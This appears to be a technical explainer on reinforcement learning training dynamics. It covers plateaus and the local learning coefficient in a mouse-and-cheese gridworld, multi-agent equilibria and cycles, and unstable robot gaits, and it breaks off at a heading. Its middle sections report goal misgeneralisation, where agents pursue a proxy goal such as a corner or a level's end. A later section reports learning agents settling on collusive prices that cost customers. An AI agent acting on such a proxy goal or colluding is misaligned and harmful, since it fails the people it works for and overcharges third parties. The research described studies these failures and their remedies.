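In the three-armed bandit, the return stayed close to 0.9 for thousands of updates before the policy moved to the best arm. A deep network can go through several plateaus like this in one run, with a different recognisable behaviour on each. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training may settle on simple policies first, even if they earn less, because they take up more of the parameter space than complex ones.

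### Three policies in one run

The environment is an open 11 × 11 grid surrounded by a wall. A mouse and a piece of cheese start in different cells, which gives 14,520 possible states. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. If the mouse reaches the cheese after T moves, it earns γ^(T−1) and the episode ends. If it hasn't reached the cheese after 64 moves, the episode ends with a return of 0.

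The mouse always starts in a random cell. In a share α of the episodes, the cheese is also in a random cell, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. (Here α is this share and not a step size.)

The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers that takes a picture of the grid as input and outputs the probability of each move. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient algorithm. They used no critic, and they did not subtract a typical return as a baseline to reduce noise, as many implementations do. Each update used 9,600 episodes, and a run had about 8,100 updates.

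With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the policy starts out random and then usually goes through three phases:

- The drifting policy moves up or left with equal probability in every state, wherever the cheese is.
- The corner policy takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and passes through the cheese if the cheese lies on such a path.
- The cheese policy takes a shortest path to the cheese.

A drifting mouse still reaches the corner, because bumping into a wall only delays it. From a cell five rows below the corner and five columns to its right, it needs about 12.5 moves on average instead of 10. It usually misses cheese that is elsewhere, and finds only about 8% of randomly placed pieces. The corner policy finds 29%, which includes every piece that is neither below the mouse nor to its right and no others.

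To detect the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues treated a policy as a list of numbers, with four action probabilities for each state. Each phase is a set of these lists. The corner set, for example, contains every policy that never moves right or down, never pushes against the wall, and heads straight for the cheese when the cheese is directly above it or directly to its left. A policy is in a phase if its distance to the nearest member of the set is less than 15% of the largest possible distance. Thresholds between 8% and 16% give similar lengths for the corner phase. Above 16%, drifting policies start to count as corner policies, and below 5% the method detects no phases.

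The discount factor affects how long the mouse drifts, because discounting is what makes wasted moves costly. From the cell in the example above, drifting instead of taking a shortest path costs about 0.05 of return at γ = 0.97 but only 0.02 at γ = 0.99. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks for each of twelve combinations of α and γ. The number of updates before the corner phase was close to

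$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15}{1-\gamma},$$

with errors of at most about 9%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 updates.

Some runs skip the corner phase. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from drifting to following the cheese policy, as did some runs with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. At α = 1, the corner is no better than any other cell, so the phases in which the policy favours it don't appear. At α = 0, the corner policy already earns the highest possible return, so the cheese policy can't earn more.

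### The local learning coefficient

The explanation needs a measure of how much of the parameter space a solution takes up. Take a solution w\* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose regret is less than ε above the regret at w\*. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, typically as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) for supervised learning, with a loss in place of the regret. They built on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many different parameters give the same behaviour.

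Suppose a policy has one parameter w and its regret is w². The regret is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴ instead, it is flatter near its minimum, so the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on the regret adds nothing to λ.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters. The round bowl w₁² + w₂² has a coefficient of 1. The function w₁²w₂⁴ has a coefficient of only 1/4, because it is zero along both axes and nearly zero at many points close to them.

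Each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a good enough parameter setting takes λ more bits. The coefficient can therefore serve as a measure of complexity. It describes how precisely the parameters must be set, whereas the number of parameters is the same for all three mouse policies.

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a deep network. Elliott and colleagues instead started from the trained parameters and let a sampling algorithm take noisy steps around them, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in regret during this walk, multiplied by 1,000 at their settings. They did this for 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

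| Policy | Episodes that reach the cheese | Regret | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 45% | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | 57.5% | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese | 100% | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The success rates and regrets are for exact versions of the three policies, and the coefficients are averages over checkpoints in each phase. At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the coefficient rose sharply. The size of the weights, however, grew steadily throughout training.

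Late in the cheese phase, the coefficient fell slowly in every run, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The parameters were still moving among settings that produce nearly the same policy, apparently towards those with more equally good neighbours.

Elliott and colleagues also repeated the estimate using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner and cheese policies both have zero regret in these episodes, so they get the same return. The coefficient still often jumped, or began to change at a different rate, when training moved from one policy to the other. However, these estimates were much noisier.

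### The free energy formula

The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner. It doesn't hold a single parameter setting w but a probability distribution over all of them. After n trajectories (recorded episodes), the density at w is proportional to

$$e^{-nG_n(w)} \times \text{prior}(w),$$

where Gₙ(w) is the regret of w estimated from those trajectories. Trajectories can come from other policies, because the estimate reweights each one by how much more or less likely w would have been to produce it.

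The total weight near a solution with regret G follows from two facts. Parameters with a regret more than about 1/n above G contribute little, because the exponential makes them negligible. The volume of the remaining parameters is proportional to (1/n)^λ, by the definition of λ. The weight is therefore roughly e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n.$$

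A lower free energy means more weight. Elliott and colleagues proved this formula for reinforcement learning, up to terms that grow more slowly than log n.

Now compare a simple policy, with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, to a more complex one with a lower regret G₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. The simple policy has more weight as long as

$$n\,(G_1 - G_2) < (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n.$$

Since n grows faster than log n, the better policy always replaces the other eventually. The switch happens when n/log n equals (λ₂ − λ₁)/(G₁ − G₂).

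The measured coefficients of the drifting and corner policies differ by 97.8. If, for illustration, their regrets differ by 0.1, the switch comes abruptly when n/log n reaches 978, at about 8,900 trajectories. At 8,000 trajectories, the drifting policy has more than 10³⁴ times the weight of the corner policy, and at 9,800 the corner policy outweighs the drifting policy by at least as large a factor.

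Elliott and colleagues predicted from this that deep reinforcement learning would move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and that the coefficient would rise at each drop.

### How well the formula fits the runs

Both predictions held in the gridworld. But the formula describes how a distribution over all parameters changes with data, while gradient descent moves one parameter setting in small steps. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved a link between the two. They rely on a 2023 conjecture by Chen and others, made for supervised learning, that each sudden transition in training has a counterpart in the Bayesian learner.

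The idealised learner would leave the drifting policy before completing its first update, which uses 9,600 episodes. The actual runs needed about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes.

The predicted order of the transitions also conflicts with the observed runs. With the regrets in the table, the corner policy overtakes the drifting policy at about 6,000 trajectories. The same calculation for the corner and cheese policies, with a coefficient difference of 202.5 and a regret difference of 0.37, gives about 4,600. The cheese policy would therefore overtake the corner policy before the corner policy overtook drifting, and the idealised learner would skip the corner phase, but 23 of the 25 runs went through all three phases.

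This probably isn't an artifact of averaging. Elliott and colleagues compared the two transitions within each of these 23 runs to check that the coefficient isn't just the regret rescaled. The coefficient rose more per unit of regret removed in the move from drifting to the corner policy than in the move from the corner policy to the cheese policy, which is the pattern that leads to skipping. The formula omits smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, and these might matter at such small n. Still, the long stay at the corner policy seems to need another explanation, perhaps a small gradient there, as on the bandit's plateau.

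The effect of α supports the same conclusion. A larger α increases the regret difference between the drifting and corner policies, so according to the formula, the switch should come earlier. But in the runs, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delayed the switch by about 200 updates.

Some of the mismatch may come from the estimates. For the cheese policy, a coefficient of 328.7 corresponds to an average rise in regret of 0.33, when the best possible return is only about 0.86. The estimate therefore describes a fairly wide region around the solution, whereas λ is defined in the limit of small ε. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a related criticism of such estimators in general, that they need an ad hoc term to keep the sampler near its start and take many passes through the data to stabilise.

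The theorem also has conditions that are hard to check or that often fail:

- The solutions must be local minima of the regret. A long plateau isn't evidence of a minimum, since the bandit's plateau was next to an unstable fixed point.
- A local minimum that isn't optimal must satisfy a further condition on the variance of the regret estimate.
- No trajectory may earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in the gridworld because every move has a fixed result. But where rewards are random, a lucky trajectory can exceed the expected return.

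The last condition rules out many tasks with random outcomes. All the experimental evidence comes from one small grid and one type of network. There is good evidence in this setting that the coefficient rises at each transition, but not that the free energy formula explains when transitions happen.

### When the cheese moves

At α = 0, the corner policy and the cheese policy have the same regret in training, so they differ only in the formula's coefficient term. The cheese policy has the higher coefficient, so more data never helps it. A network trained this way does learn to go to the corner. It gets the maximum training return, but if the cheese is moved, the mouse still goes to the corner and finds the cheese only by luck.

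*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this kind of failure in several video games. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach a different goal from the one that earned the reward. A mouse that got stuck in an unfamiliar maze would instead show a failure of capability. The reward function isn't at fault, since it rewarded only the cheese throughout training.

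In the platform game CoinRun, the player dodges enemies to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

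An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the reward in training. In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

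Langosco and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic in CoinRun had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When they made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

A description such as "it goes to the corner" can also be too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to that corner and sometimes to the cheese.

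### How rare the informative levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how often training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may stop at this policy. Their theorem generalizes this example, but it shows only that training can end this way, not that it is likely to.

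The free energy formula is meant to fill this gap, because it also ranks policies that are about equally good. In the open grid, the regret difference between the corner and cheese policies is about 0.62α. With the coefficients unchanged, the cheese policy would overtake the corner policy at about 4,600 trajectories for α = 0.6 and at about 420,000 for α = 0.01. Since the formula fits the timing of the runs poorly, only the direction of this effect is credible: the cheese policy takes over later when α is smaller.

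Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary training in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. Agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. When the cheese was instead usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from pursuing the dish. The share needed depends on the task, and 2% worked well in earlier CoinRun experiments.

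Their remedy is to use a second algorithm, called an adversary, to find levels where the current policy has high regret and train the agent on them more often. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so such levels become common in training. If the policy can see the whole level and training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its regret is at most ε on any mix of levels.

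In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of the underlying levels. The strongest method edited existing levels and calculated regret using each level's exact best return. It worked in all three test environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

In most tasks, however, the best return is unknown and must be estimated. In the game with keys and chests, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret. The adversary helps only if it can find or create levels that separate the two goals and the reward in those rare levels is correct.

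### Simple features and the order of training

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents learn a wrong goal when it is simpler than the intended one, or when progress towards it is rewarded more often. It is hard to tell in advance which goal is simpler for a network. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape.

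Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their own mazes, where shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then tested them on mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24. The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object for each agent, and could then predict which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit.

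Most of these agents trained on one goal and then on another. Features of the earlier goal continued to influence the agents even when the later goal did not involve them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new feature less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of two such goals could substantially change an agent's final choices.

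This is hard to reconcile with the idealised learner, which adds up the evidence from all its trajectories and so would reach the same distribution in either order. In these networks, the final policy depends on the path training took as well as on the data.

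## Two agents learning together: several equilibria, and cycles

In the cases so far, a single policy learned in an environment with fixed rules. When two policies learn side by side, each is part of the other's environment, so one learner's rewards change whenever the other updates. Convergence proofs for a single learner then no longer apply, even if both learners use an algorithm that converges when only one agent is learning.

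### A stag hunt with two attractors

In a stag hunt, two hunters choose at the same time between a stag and a hare. Each earns 4 if both hunt the stag, and a hunter who hunts it alone earns 0. A hunter who chooses the hare earns 3 whatever the other does.

Suppose hunter 2 chooses the stag with probability y. The stag is then worth 4y to hunter 1 on average, and the hare is worth 3. If y is 0.8, hunter 1's Q-learning table converges to 3.2 for the stag and 3 for the hare, so the stag is better. If hunter 2's learning then lowers y to 0.7, the stag is worth only 2.8 and the hare becomes better. For each value of y the table still has a single attracting fixed point, but that point moves as y changes.

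The way to recover a system with fixed rules is to track both policies at once. Let x be the probability that hunter 1 chooses the stag. If both hunters follow the natural gradient, the pair changes as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4y-3), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(4x-3).$$

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model the share of a population that follows each strategy. If x and y start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations reduce to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3). From any start below 3/4, x falls to 0 and both hunters end up with hares, while from any start above 3/4, x rises to 1 and they end up with the stag.

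Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no learner can raise its return by changing only its own policy. A hunter whose partner always hunts hares has zero regret for doing the same, although both would earn more if they switched together. A third equilibrium, at x = y = 3/4, where both choices earn 3, is unstable.

When the hunters start with different probabilities of hunting the stag, a high probability for one can make up for a lower probability for the other. If x starts at 0.9, the pair learns to hunt the stag as long as y starts above about 0.54. However, only about 16% of all pairs of starting probabilities lead to both hunting the stag.

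### Matching pennies: cycles without convergence

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads half the time.

Let u and v be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected return is 4uv and player 2's is −4uv. If each player follows the gradient with respect to its own probability, then du/dt = 4v and dv/dt = −4u. The squared distance from the equilibrium, u² + v², never changes, so the point (u, v) circles the equilibrium forever. These circles aren't limit cycles, because the starting point determines the circle and no circle attracts nearby trajectories.

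Discrete updates do worse because they move the pair away from the equilibrium. With step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η². If η is 0.025, the distance grows by about 0.5% per update. A pair that starts 0.1 away spirals outwards and, after about 320 updates and five turns, reaches a distance of 0.5, where a probability can hit 0 or 1.

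Shrinking steps don't fix this. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total growth is finite, but the distance never falls. With steps of 0.1/n, the distance ends up about 13% larger than at the start, and the pair keeps turning, but ever more slowly.

The average policy stays much closer to equilibrium than the current policy does. Each update changes v by −4ηu, so the sum of u over T updates is the total change in v divided by −4η. As long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, v can't change by more than 1, so the average of u is within 1/(4ηT) of zero. After 300 updates with η = 0.025, player 1's average probability of heads is within about 0.03 of 1/2, while the current probability swings between roughly 0.06 and 0.94 during a cycle.

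A claim that learning converges in such a game may therefore apply only to the average policy. A player can use the average policy by picking one of its past policies at random for each game. A player that instead uses its latest policy, say 80% heads, would lose 0.6 per game to an opponent who always shows tails.

*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) compares the replicator equation with actual training runs. With small learning rates, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient closely followed the equation's paths. Two deep Q-networks playing matching pennies moved in expanding cycles. Over eight runs, the set of parameters they visited had a fractal dimension of about 1.15 (a point has dimension 0 and a closed loop has dimension 1). A noisy cycle is a plausible reading, but nearby paths also moved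 apart slightly on average, which is a sign of chaos by the paper's criteria.

When the networks' rate of random moves decayed to zero, the parameters settled. But a greedy policy always shows the same side, so one player then loses every game. That pair of policies is a fixed point of learning but not an equilibrium of the game.

### Are attractors equilibria, and equilibria attractors?

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, asked whether every attracting point of gradient learning is a Nash equilibrium, and whether every Nash equilibrium attracts gradient learning. The answers depend on the type of game:

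| Type of game | Is every attracting point an equilibrium? | Does every equilibrium attract? |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | No |
| Zero-sum, two players | No | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Potential | Yes | No |

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. It is one of the exceptions to the proof, which needs each player's return to curve downwards at the equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player's return is a straight line in its own probability of choosing heads. An entropy bonus adds the missing curvature. With a bonus weight of 0.25 and the same step size of 0.025, a pair of policies near the equilibrium moves about 2% closer to it with each update. The bonus would usually shift the equilibrium, but it doesn't in this game because the game is symmetric.

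Two learners can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium because they react to each other. Suppose learner 1 chooses x to make x² + 2xy + y²/2 small and learner 2 chooses y to make it large. At x = 0 the expression is y²/2, so y = 0 is learner 2's worst choice and (0, 0) is not an equilibrium. Yet if both learners follow their gradients, dx/dt = −2x − 2y and dy/dt = 2x + y, and they converge to (0, 0) from every starting point. If y rises slightly above 0, learner 2's gradient pushes it up further, but x falls in response. Once x is below −y/2, learner 2's gradient changes sign and y comes back down.

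In a potential game, the gradient of a single function with respect to each player's policy equals the gradient of that player's return. The learners all climb this function, so they can't cycle. The stag hunt is a potential game with the function 4xy − 3x − 3y. This function equals 0 when both hunt hares and −2 when both hunt the stag, so a higher potential doesn't mean a higher return. The unstable equilibrium at 3/4 is a saddle point of the function. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient learning from a random start converges to such a point with probability zero.

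Missing that equilibrium does no harm in the stag hunt, where both alternatives are at least as good. It could matter more in linear-quadratic games, in which several controllers steer one linear system and each has its own quadratic cost. Policy gradient is known to find the best solution when there is only one controller. Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random two-player systems for each setting of the costs and calculated a Nash equilibrium for each system. In the worst settings, that equilibrium was a saddle point in about 25% of the games. They didn't train the learners, so the experiment doesn't show where the learners would have gone instead.

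Outside potential games, learning may also fail to converge to a point. Mazumdar and colleagues note that gradient learning in a two-player game can follow the equations of the Van der Pol oscillator, which has a limit cycle, and in a three-player game those of the Lorenz system, which is chaotic.

### A guarantee close to an equilibrium

For policy gradient in general stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents, the main positive result is local. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, proved that the learners converge to certain equilibria if they start close enough. Let φ contain the parameters of all the learners, and let v(φ) contain each learner's own policy gradient. The condition on the equilibrium φ\* is that, for some positive μ and every φ within a certain distance of φ\*,

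$$\langle v(\phi),\, \phi-\phi^*\rangle \le -\mu\,\|\phi-\phi^*\|^2.$$

The left-hand side measures how far the joint update points away from φ\*, so the condition requires the update to point toward φ\*. The squared distance to φ\* is then a Lyapunov function inside this ball. The parameters converge to φ\* if the step sizes satisfy the classical conditions.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as convergence with probability one from anywhere in the ball. This seems too strong for sampled gradients, because a few unlucky samples early on could push the parameters out of the ball, and the paper's follow-up theorem adds the assumption that they stay inside. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to a wider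 family of gradient methods with a more cautious guarantee that, for any small η, they converge with probability at least 1 − η if the step sizes are small enough.

The theorem applies only to starts inside the ball, which is usually smaller than the true basin. If the stag hunters use their probabilities directly as parameters and follow the plain gradient, the condition holds in any ball around the stag equilibrium with a radius below 0.354. Such a ball covers up to about 10% of all starts. The true basin contains every start with x + y above 1.5, which is 12.5% of all starts.

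Under the natural gradient, the basin was 16%, although the game and its equilibria were the same. A pair that starts at (0.9, 0.55) learns to hunt hares under the plain gradient and the stag under the natural gradient. A designer can therefore influence which equilibrium the learners reach by changing only the algorithm.

### Steering learners into a better basin

One approach is for each learner to take into account how its policy will affect the other's next update. In the stag hunt, suppose hunter 1 expects hunter 2 to change y by η(4x − 3) before the next hunt. The slope of hunter 1's return is then

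$$4y - 3 + \eta\,(32x - 12)$$

instead of 4y − 3. Of the extra amount, 16ηx comes from hunter 2's response: if hunter 1 chooses the stag more often, hunter 2 will too. If both hunters reason this way with η = 0.05 and start with equal probabilities, the border between the basins falls from 0.75 to about 0.64.

Shcherbinin and colleagues studied a more elaborate version called Meta-MAPG, which looks several updates ahead and considers both the learner's own future updates and its partner's. They tested it in a stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns a player more than cooperating, but both players earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Repetition makes cooperation possible because each player can respond to what the other did before. The success rates over 100 runs, with success meaning that the pair ended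 up cooperating, were:

| Method | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own future updates only | 27% | 8% |
| Partner's future updates only | 42% | 32% |
| Both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

Meta-MAPG's gain over ordinary policy gradient comes from anticipating the partner. On a grid of 441 starting points for the stag hunt, Meta-MAPG succeeded from 72 where ordinary policy gradient failed, and from every one where ordinary policy gradient succeeded. Larger updates alone don't explain the improvement, because ordinary policy gradient still succeeded from only about 27% of starts when its updates were scaled up to the same size.

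The correction also moves the fixed points, so if it stays on, a run may settle near an equilibrium of the original game rather than at one. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose switching it off once the pair has entered the desired basin, after which the local theorem applies again. Switching it off made little difference in the stag hunt, where the success rate was 42.5%, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on.

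Their theory assumes that the correction points towards the desired equilibrium, which they could check only indirectly. In the stag hunt, the correction mostly pointed that way. With neural networks, the benefit almost disappeared. In a cooking game that requires two players to cooperate, the typical run scored zero with every method. Anticipating only the partner gave the highest average score, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary training, but one of 25 runs produced nearly all of that. In a neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in mutual defection.

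Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, change the basins without modelling the other learner. Both learners keep their policies fixed for a long batch of rounds, and each uses the batch to estimate the values of its best response. With a hard update, the learner switches to that response immediately. With a soft update, it moves the values it acts on only a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates, so its policy changes only when the order of two actions flips.

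They prove that, with large enough batches, this method reaches an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games. In these games, players starting from any combination of policies can reach an equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, with one player changing policy at a time. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic when the players cannot randomize, because one of them can always gain by switching sides.

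The test case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learners remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For a middle range of discount factors, there are two equilibria: one where both always defect, and one where both play grim trigger, which means cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round. Outside this range, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Suppose one learner always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each learner's best response is the other's current policy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. With hard updates, each is equally likely to switch first, so half of these runs end in cooperation. With very small soft updates, each learner's estimated advantage for its current action shrinks gradually until it changes sign, and it shrinks faster for the learner with more to gain from switching. If the defector's gain is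 three times the other's and the starting advantages are spread evenly, the defector switches first in about 83% of cases, and both then play grim trigger.

Over all starting policies, hard updates lead to cooperation in 25% of runs. Soft updates can produce any share between 6.25% and 75%, depending on the rewards and settings. In one example, mutual cooperation earns 0.8, mutual defection 0.5, defecting against a cooperator 1 and cooperating against a defector 0. If the learners are patient and rarely explore, soft updates with very small step sizes then lead to cooperation in about 34% to 69% of runs. Simulations with 2,000 runs per setting agreed with the bounds at the smallest step sizes, though they used exact best-response values and so had no sampling noise.

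Soft updates amplify whichever equilibrium has the larger gains from switching. With other rewards, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so soft updates do not inherently favour cooperation.

### Stable prices that cost the customers

In the stag hunt, the better equilibrium is better for everyone. But an equilibrium is defined only by the learners' returns. For example, two shops might compete for ten customers each day, with each shop charging 2 or 3. The cheaper shop gets all the customers, and if the prices are equal, each gets five. Each shop earns 10 if both charge 2 and 15 if both charge 3. A shop that undercuts a rival charging 3 earns 20 that day.

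Suppose both shops charge 3 unless their prices differed on either of the last two days, in which case they charge 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shop that keeps to this rule gets a return of 150. Undercutting once earns it 20 that day but causes two days of low prices, so its return is only about 146. Deviating during those two days also loses money. The rule is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that any change by one shop alone lowers its return. The shops need no agreement or communication to sustain it, and customers pay 30 a day instead of 20.

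Always charging 2 is also a strict equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that learning can settle on either kind of outcome. According to the folk theorem of game theory, patient players in a repeated game can sustain nearly every possible combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues build on this theorem by showing that strict equilibria with limited memory can come as close as desired to any such combination. If two Q-learners start with tables close enough to one of these equilibria and use small enough steps, their greedy policies stay there forever with probability at least 1 − η. The result for gradient methods is similar. Random exploration can still set off price wars, so profits during Q-learning may be lower than at the equilibrium.

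They conclude from this that collusion is an inherent feature of learning by several agents. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it covers only learners that start near a collusive equilibrium, and the competitive equilibrium is stable in the same sense. How often ordinary starting points lead to high prices depends on the sizes of the basins of attraction, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave as an open problem. In simulations, Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that independent Q-learners can arrive at collusive prices. Martucci and colleagues report that this finding remains disputed, partly because critics consider the simulated training times implausibly long.

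## Simulated walking robots: large changes in return from small updates

Even when a simulated walking robot trains alone, a single small update to its policy can cut its return by more than half. By contrast, policy churn in Atari games hardly changed the return.

### The distribution of returns after one update

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such drops happen. Its main experiments used four robots in the physics simulator Brax: a four-legged ant, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" that runs in a vertical plane. The policy is a neural network that sets the force at each joint.

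They first removed every other source of randomness. Each episode started from the same state, the physics was deterministic, and the policy always chose the same action in the same state. The return then depended only on the policy's parameters, so one episode of up to 1,000 moves was enough to measure it.

An update is still random because the algorithm computes it from a random batch of data. Different batches can turn the same starting policy into slightly different policies, each with its own return. Rahn and colleagues call the distribution of these returns the post-update return distribution.

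The experiments used simulated robots trained with PPO and with TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods that learn from a replay buffer. Each algorithm had 20 runs with ten saved policies per run, for a total of 600 policies. For each policy, 1,000 separate trials started from the same saved parameters, applied a single update, and then ran one episode.

They described the bad outcomes using the left-tail probability, the share of updates after which the return is less than half its most common value. For example, suppose one policy has a return of 3,000 after every update, and another has a return of 3,300 after 90% of updates and 300 after the other 10%. Both average 3,000, but the left-tail probability is 0 for the first and 10% for the second.

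Real policies differed in much the same way. Among policies with similar average returns, some almost never failed after an update, while others failed after as many as about 10% of updates. Two hopper policies trained with SAC had similar returns but different gaits. One hopped upright and stayed stable after updates, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster but failed much more often.

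Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing episodes from the same neighbourhood to find out how the failures happen. The robot collected reward at almost exactly the same rate in both until it suddenly misstepped in the failing one. The walker then fell, which ended the episode. The half-cheetah's episodes don't end early, so it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The update had therefore changed the gait enough to cause a stumble without making the whole gait worse.

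These noisy neighbourhoods don't seem to be specific to reinforcement learning updates. When Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies, the copies had a similar left-tail probability on average.

### Straight paths between policies

A neighbourhood covers only one update, so Rahn and colleagues also looked at the landscape between policies that were far apart. They measured the return at points along the straight line between two policies' parameters.

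The line between two policies from different runs usually crossed regions of very low return, but the line between two policies from the same run usually did not, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. A larger test used 500 pairs of each kind per task and 100 intermediate policies per pair. An intermediate policy counted as a collapse if its average return after slight random changes to its parameters was below 10% of the return of the worse policy in the pair. Pairs from the same run had far fewer collapses.

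Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours and stays within a single basin of the return landscape. The low returns at points between the parameters of different runs are weaker evidence for separate basins. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their weights, leaves the policy unchanged but moves the parameters a long way. Two runs could therefore learn similar gaits with their units in a different order, and a policy made by mixing their parameters would still fail. A curved path between the two sets of parameters might also avoid the region of low returns.

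Some of the paths within a run are useful in practice because they lead from a noisy neighbourhood to a smooth one at about the same return. So a more stable policy can exist nearby even though ordinary training doesn't move towards it.

### Rejecting updates with a bad lower tail

To find such policies without knowing where they are, Rahn and colleagues added a test to TD3:

1. Sample many possible updates from the current policy and average the worst 10% of the resulting returns.
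2. Make one update and calculate the same average for the new policy.
3. Keep the update if the new average is no lower than the old one, within a small tolerance. Otherwise, restore the previous networks and replay buffer.

The average of the worst 10% is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the example above, it is 3,000 for the first policy and 300 for the second. The left-tail probability would be a poor test on its own, because a robot that always falls over immediately would get the best possible score, zero, since its returns can't drop any lower.

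Rahn and colleagues took at least ten starting policies per task and ran 40 updates from each five times, with and without this test. Across the four tasks, the left-tail probability fell more with rejection than with ordinary TD3. Forty updates are a tiny part of a normal run, so the experiment doesn't show whether rejection would also work from the start of training.

The test also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 sampled updates and episodes of 1,000 moves, evaluating one new policy would take a million simulated moves, as many as an entire TD3 training run in the study.

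### Penalising extreme returns

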